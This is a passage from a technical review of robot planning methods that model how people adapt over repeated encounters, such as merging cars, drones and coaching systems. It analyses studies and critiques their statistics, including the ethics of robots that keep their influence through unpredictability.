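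For example, $z$ could be whether a driver is currently defensive or aggressive, and φ could be the rule "become defensive when a car merges in front of me". After many such merges, the driver might switch to another rule, such as speeding up to close the gap. Each merge therefore affects the driver immediately through $z$ and after a delay through φ.

### Planning with two hidden quantities

The robot can measure where the cars are, but it has to infer $z$ and φ from what the person does. Sagheb and colleagues model this as a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the planner can see only part of the state. The robot holds a belief about $z$ and φ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions. It then looks for the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining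 encounters, allowing for how the action will change the person and what the robot will learn from their response.

Suppose the driver in the merging game switches roles like the simulated driver described earlier. The driver changes from follower to leader after more than three merges in the last six encounters. After a crash, the driver becomes a follower again and the count restarts. The table compares three ways of playing 100 encounters with this driver.

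| The robot's policy | Crashes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Merge every time | 20 | −80 |
| Merge every other time | 0 | 250 |
| Never merge | 0 | 100 |

A planner with a fixed model merges every time. It earns 4 in each of the first four encounters and loses 20 in the fifth, and then the cycle repeats. A planner whose model includes the driver's rule can merge every other time, which never triggers the switch.

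Now suppose the robot doesn't know whether this driver follows that rule or always yields, and considers the two equally likely. Merging every other time won't reveal which, because both kinds of driver then yield to every merge. If the robot merges five times in a row, it earns 20 from a driver who always yields and −4 from one who switches, an average of 8. Merging every other time would earn an average of 12.5 over five encounters, so the test loses 4.5 on average. But there is a 50% chance that the driver always yields, in which case the robot can merge every time from then on and earn an extra 1.5 per encounter. The test therefore increases the robot's expected total if more than six encounters remain afterwards. The decision process includes this calculation, but a robot on a real road would need a safer test, because this one has a 50% chance of causing a crash.

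An exact solution has to cover every belief the robot might come to hold. Sagheb and colleagues therefore use an approximate algorithm, POMCPOW, which samples guesses about the hidden values and simulates possible futures from them. Each extra person adds another $z$ and φ, and they leave open which simplifications would work for a robot among several people.

### Earlier planners as special cases

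This framework yields the Stackelberg planner if $z$ is the robot's own plan and φ is dropped. The robot knows its own plan, so nothing is hidden, and the problem becomes the nested optimisation that Sadigh's group used. This derivation also assumes that people can see everything the robot is about to do, whereas in the general framework they see only what it has already done.

Latent-strategy methods, which learn $z$ over repeated encounters, are the special case in which φ stays constant. They also replace the robot's belief with a single best estimate and plan as though all the hidden values will become known at the next step. Because such a planner expects to learn these values whatever it does, it has no reason to act to gain information, and would never merge five times in a row just to find out which rule a driver follows.

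The general framework does not specify what φ is or how it changes, so a designer has to supply the possible response rules and the ways people move between them. The robot can anticipate only the changes this model can represent.

### Simulated people who change their response rule

Sagheb and colleagues first tested their planner on a simulated highway, where the driver switched roles according to the rule in the merging example. The robot car started ahead and tried to slow the driver down without crashing. In 100 encounters, compared with a Stackelberg planner, the driver made less progress (t(99) = −10.73), the cars collided less often (t(99) = −16.01) and the robot earned more reward (t(99) = 14.42), all with p < 0.001.

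The comparison favoured the new planner because the simulated driver switched between acting first and acting second, which were the planner's two candidate values of φ. The result shows how much a robot can gain when its model includes the right kind of change. A driver who adapted in a way the model did not include would have been a harder test. The statistics also appear to treat the 100 encounters as independent, although the driver's role in each one depended on what had happened before.

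A second simulation compared the planner with a latent-strategy method in three tasks, with 50 simulated people and 100 encounters per person. A robot chased a person around a circle, a car tried to pass a driver who kept changing lanes, and a robot arm tried to reach for the same object as a person. The planner succeeded significantly more often in all three tasks. In the chase, it trapped the person at the top of the circle. This time the robot had to learn how each person chose their next position, lane or object, but the people still followed rules that the researchers had written.

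### Twenty drivers beside a car that expects them to adapt

The best evidence with real people comes from the driving study in which the fixed planner had more collisions at an intersection. Each of the 20 participants drove beside three automated cars, one using the new planner, one using a Stackelberg planner, and one using a Stackelberg planner with random noise added to its actions. Participants met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection.

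In both settings, participants made less progress beside the new planner than beside either of the other two (p < 0.001). Its reward was also higher, but this is nearly the same finding, because the car was again rewarded mainly for slowing people down. At the intersection, the new planner had fewer collisions than the noisy car. On the highway, the two had about the same number (p = 0.87), possibly because drivers kept weaving between lanes to get past.

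Participants also found the new car harder to predict than the Stackelberg car (p < 0.05) or the noisy one (p < 0.001), and felt that they had to change their own driving more. The car's influence may therefore have lasted because the planner anticipated how drivers would adapt, or because drivers couldn't work out what the car would do. Separating these explanations would require a comparison with an equally unpredictable car that used a fixed human model. The noisy car doesn't provide that comparison because participants found it easier to predict.

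### Making the robot harder to anticipate

If unpredictability is enough to preserve influence, a planner doesn't need the full framework. In 2022, Sagheb and colleagues proposed three cheaper changes to the Stackelberg planner:

- Add random noise to the robot's actions, within limits that make the noise unlikely to cause a collision.
- Reward the robot for moving differently from before, measured by how far its new trajectory is from the most similar earlier one.
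- Reward the robot for keeping the person unsure of what it wants.

The third change assumes that the person is trying to work out part of the robot's reward, such as whether it cares about avoiding collisions. They hold a belief $b$ about this and update it after watching the robot. The planner maximises

$$R_R+\lambda\,\mathcal H(b_{\text{next}})$$

where $R_R$ is the robot's usual reward, $\mathcal H$ is entropy and λ sets how much the robot values the person's uncertainty.

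The merging game shows why this can work. Suppose the robot starts to merge and can still pull back if the driver goes. A driver who expects it to pull back with probability $p$ gets 2 by yielding and expects $4p-20(1-p)=24p-20$ from going, so they go only if $p$ is above about 92%. If the robot always pulls back, a driver who has learned this goes every time, so the robot gets 1 and the driver gets 4. If it pulls back nine times in ten, the driver expects only 1.6 from going, so a driver who best-responds yields. The robot then gets 4 and the driver gets 2.

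A noisy driver makes this policy dangerous, because yielding and going are now worth almost the same to them. At β = 0.1, they yield only 51% of the time, and about one encounter in 20 ends in a crash. The robot's average payoff is 1.5, compared with 2.35 if it always pulled back.

The 2022 paper tested all three changes on five kinds of simulated driver. Two imitated real participants, one using their first four highway encounters with a Stackelberg car and the other using their last four. Of the other three, one best-responded to the robot, one expected it to repeat its recent average path, and one inferred whether it would avoid a collision. The third change slowed all five kinds of driver more than the plain Stackelberg planner or added noise did. This is odd because the imitators and the best-responder follow fixed rules and cannot become unsure about the robot. The planner may have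 slowed them by driving more assertively.

Sagheb and colleagues then tested the third change on people. The 2025 paper reports the same experiment and describes the method as an approximation to the paper's framework that looks one belief update ahead. There, $z$ is what the person wants and φ is what the person believes the robot wants.

Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a small drone crossed their path. Each person met two versions of the drone 25 times. The Stackelberg drone always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The other drone switched at random between a shorter distance and a longer one. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001).

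The test is hard to interpret because its 327 degrees of freedom imply 328 pairs to compare, while 11 people with 25 encounters each give 275. Either way, it treats repeated encounters with the same person as independent. The measure also depends on the drone's rule for giving way, since a drone that sometimes lets people come closer first may back away less even if they behave as before. So the study is only moderate evidence that unpredictability made people yield.

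This approach needs no recordings of how people adapt. The designer must still supply the person's reward, a list of goals the person might think the robot has, and a formula for how the person updates their belief about the robot's goal.

### Showing people what the robot can do

Some planners make people's beliefs more accurate. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) considers a person and a robot arm clearing a table together. The arm cannot lift a full bottle at the far end of the table. The person would empty the bottle first if they knew this, but they don't.

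In their model, the robot and the person share the same rewards. The robot knows these rewards, but the person may be wrong about them. The robot acts first, and the person chooses the best response given what they believe. With a fixed probability, the person then learns the true rewards for that robot action, but nothing about the robot's other actions. An earlier model from the same group could not represent this partial learning because people in it either adopted the robot's whole policy or kept their own.

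A robot that plans with this model may fail on purpose. Suppose it can either do a job worth 4 points that the person already understands, or try to lift the bottle, which is worth 10 points if the person has emptied it and 0 if they haven't. If a failure has a 50% chance of teaching the person to empty the bottle, a failed attempt gives up 4 points for an even chance of gaining 6 more in every later round, so the robot should try it if at least two rounds remain afterwards.

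The best plan is fairly easy to compute if the robot can tell whether the person has learned, for instance by asking them. If the robot has to infer this from later behaviour, each of its actions can be untried, tried without the robot knowing whether the person learned from it, or understood by the person, so $m$ actions give $3^m$ states. In an experiment with people clearing a table, the model significantly improved team performance compared with policies that assumed complete adaptation.

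The robot needs to know the true rewards, what the person believes at the start, and how likely they are to learn. In this model, people's beliefs only move towards the truth, and people never forget what they have learned. Because the robot and the person share a reward, the model also can't represent a conflict like the one in the merging game.

*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings to estimate how people learn, instead of assuming a fixed probability. A neural network predicts how a person's internal model, such as how strongly they think a robot arm will respond to their commands, changes after each movement they see. Because the internal model can't be observed directly, Tian and colleagues train the network to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, assuming that people choose noisily but sensibly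 given what they believe at the time. They also assume linear motion and quadratic rewards to keep the calculation manageable. The robot then plans with the person's internal model as part of the state.

Twelve people provided recordings for training. Ten others steered a robot arm with seven joints by pointing at a webcam, while software made the arm drift to one side. They practised alone in one condition, and in the other the robot blended their commands with its own, at first exaggerating the drift so that they would notice it sooner.

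With teaching, participants' commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones (F(1,19) = 12.9, p = 0.001). However, participants did not feel they had performed better (p = 0.69) or understood the arm better (p = 0.30). Tian and colleagues suggest the sessions were too short for people to notice a difference. They measured the commands while the robot was still modifying them, so the study doesn't show whether people would have steered better alone afterwards.

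This method needs recordings of similar people learning a similar task, as well as the person's goal and the robot's true dynamics. The network models an average person, so it may fail for someone unusual. Tian and colleagues also warn that if people have a bias that the noisy-choice assumption leaves out, the network will treat it as a false belief. The robot could then influence them in unintended ways.

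### Coaching a person whose skill is growing

People may also respond better because they have become more skilled. In the merging game, if practice raises a driver's β from 0.05 to 0.1, the robot's best choice changes from waiting to merging. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea for an AI coach that shares control of a simulated racing drone with a learner. The learner's skill is a hidden number from 0 to 1, and β rises with it, so a beginner's commands are nearly random and an expert's are close to the best available.

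The coach trains on simulated learners whose skill changes after each success or failure. A success can raise or lower it, and a failure can raise it. Beginners gain most from successes, while skilled learners gain more from mistakes. The coach's reward is the learner's improvement in skill, so letting learners fail earns it more reward when they would learn more that way. With real learners, it estimates skill at each gate on the course from how quickly they fly through.

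Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people, 11 per group, to the new coach, a coach that reduced its help on a fixed schedule, or a coach that corrected the learner only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. Participants flew two test laps before and after 15 training laps, which took about 40 minutes.

| Coach | Change in lap time | Change in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
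| New coach | −27.9% (p = 0.005) | −3.52 (p < 0.001) |
| Fixed schedule | −11.3% (p = 0.21) | −2.00 (p = 0.027) |
| Smallest correction | −6.2% (p = 0.62) | −1.11 (p = 0.38) |

The p-values come from comparing each group after coaching with the same group before. None of the direct comparisons between the new coach and the others was significant (p = 0.09 to 0.16). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small groups and still count the result as support for their coach. The result is promising but doesn't establish that the new coach teaches better than a fixed schedule. People controlled only two of the drone's four inputs, which made the task easier than real drone racing.

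The coach needs an expert program that can already fly the course, a target time for each gate, taken from a pilot study, and assumed curves for how success and failure affect skill. Wang and colleagues varied these curves randomly during training so that the coach would work for different learners, but they acknowledge that real learning may vary in ways their simulation leaves out.

### When lasting influence works against the person

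A coach succeeds when the learner no longer needs it. But the automated car in the driving study succeeded when people drove more slowly than they wanted to, and the unpredictable drone relied on people not working out when it would give way. People protect themselves from a robot that keeps holding them up by learning to get round it, and a planner that models this learning in order to counter it takes that protection away.

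Unpredictability makes the problem worse, because people also use their predictions to stay safe. In the merging example, a driver facing the robot that sometimes refuses to pull back loses 2 points per encounter and can no longer tell when it is safe to go. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that robots may "mislead" people to maintain influence, and note that designers usually try to make a robot's intentions clear.

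In 2025 they argued that robots will influence people whether or not designers intend it. A car that always gives way, for instance, may teach drivers to be aggressive around it. They concluded that robots should model their long-term effects on people so that designers can regulate those effects. They also gave examples of influence that benefits other road users, such as a car that keeps a speeding driver to a safe speed. The 2022 paper adds that human drivers vary their behaviour too.

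If robots inevitably influence people, that is a good reason to predict the influence. A planner that could predict which manoeuvres make drivers more aggressive could avoid them. But inevitability doesn't justify increasing a robot's influence in ways that leave people worse off, and the framework maximises only the robot's reward. In the experiment, the car's reward included no speed limit, so the car gained reward by slowing down even a driver who was already going slowly.

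A designer could give weight to the person's reward, as Burger and colleagues' courteous planner does. In the merging example, the robot would then again pull back every time once the weight on the driver's reward passed 0.6, the same threshold as before.

A robot can also benefit from being predictable, as Karabag and colleagues showed with a car that did better when pedestrians could anticipate it. Whether predictability helps depends on what people would do if they knew the robot's policy. A driver who knows that the robot will merge yields, so the robot gains by making its intention clear. If it plans to pull back, it gains by hiding this, because a driver who knew would go. The objection is therefore strongest when influence depends on people not knowing something that would help them.

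A robot that gives a person accurate information can also pressure them. In one of Tian and colleagues' simulations, a person wanted to put an object on a tray, not noticing that the tray was too full. The robot was rewarded only for doing the task well with little intervention, yet it learned to exert more effort early on until the person preferred the empty tray. This helped because the researchers had assumed that the robot knew best. If its sensors had been wrong, the same planner would have steered the person towards the wrong tray.

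### Asking people for as little as possible

A robot can instead leave people as free as its task allows. *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that doesn't need to know what the person wants. The robot and the person take turns, for example placing blocks on a three-by-three grid. Before they start, a program computes constraints for each of them. The robot's constraints leave it many strategies instead of a single plan. The person's constraints rule out only behaviour that would stop the robot from ever completing its task.

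During the task, the robot chooses at random among the actions its constraints allow, so if the person keeps blocking one way of succeeding, the robot will eventually try another. It always warns the person about a move that would make its task impossible. Otherwise, it asks for cooperation only when the person breaks their constraints more often than the designer's threshold allows. Gitelson and colleagues prove that the robot will succeed if the person eventually does what it asks.

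They tested the planner in Overcooked with a simulated person, using thresholds from 0 to 10% and repeating each test ten times:

- When both players wanted soup with three onions, the robot never had to ask for anything.
- When the robot wanted three onions and the person wanted two, no soup could suit both. With a threshold of 7%, about half the soups suited each player, so in effect they took turns.
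- When the robot wanted at least two onions and the person at most two, a two-onion soup suited both. The robot satisfied its own recipe in more than 70% of runs even when it rarely asked, and in up to 95% when it asked more often. The person always got a soup they wanted.

A person also did the block task with a real robot arm, but only to show that the system works. So nobody has measured whether people follow these requests or find them annoying.

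The planner needs a complete list of states and moves, with about 7,000 states for the blocks and about 68,000 for the kitchen. It doesn't require the person's reward, their β or a model of how they learn, but it adapts by trying things at random, so it doesn't get better at predicting a particular person. It would also be hard to use on a road, where people don't take turns and a random choice can be dangerous. The guarantee has no time limit, which is acceptable in a kitchen that keeps making soup but not for a car that has to merge before the slip road ends.
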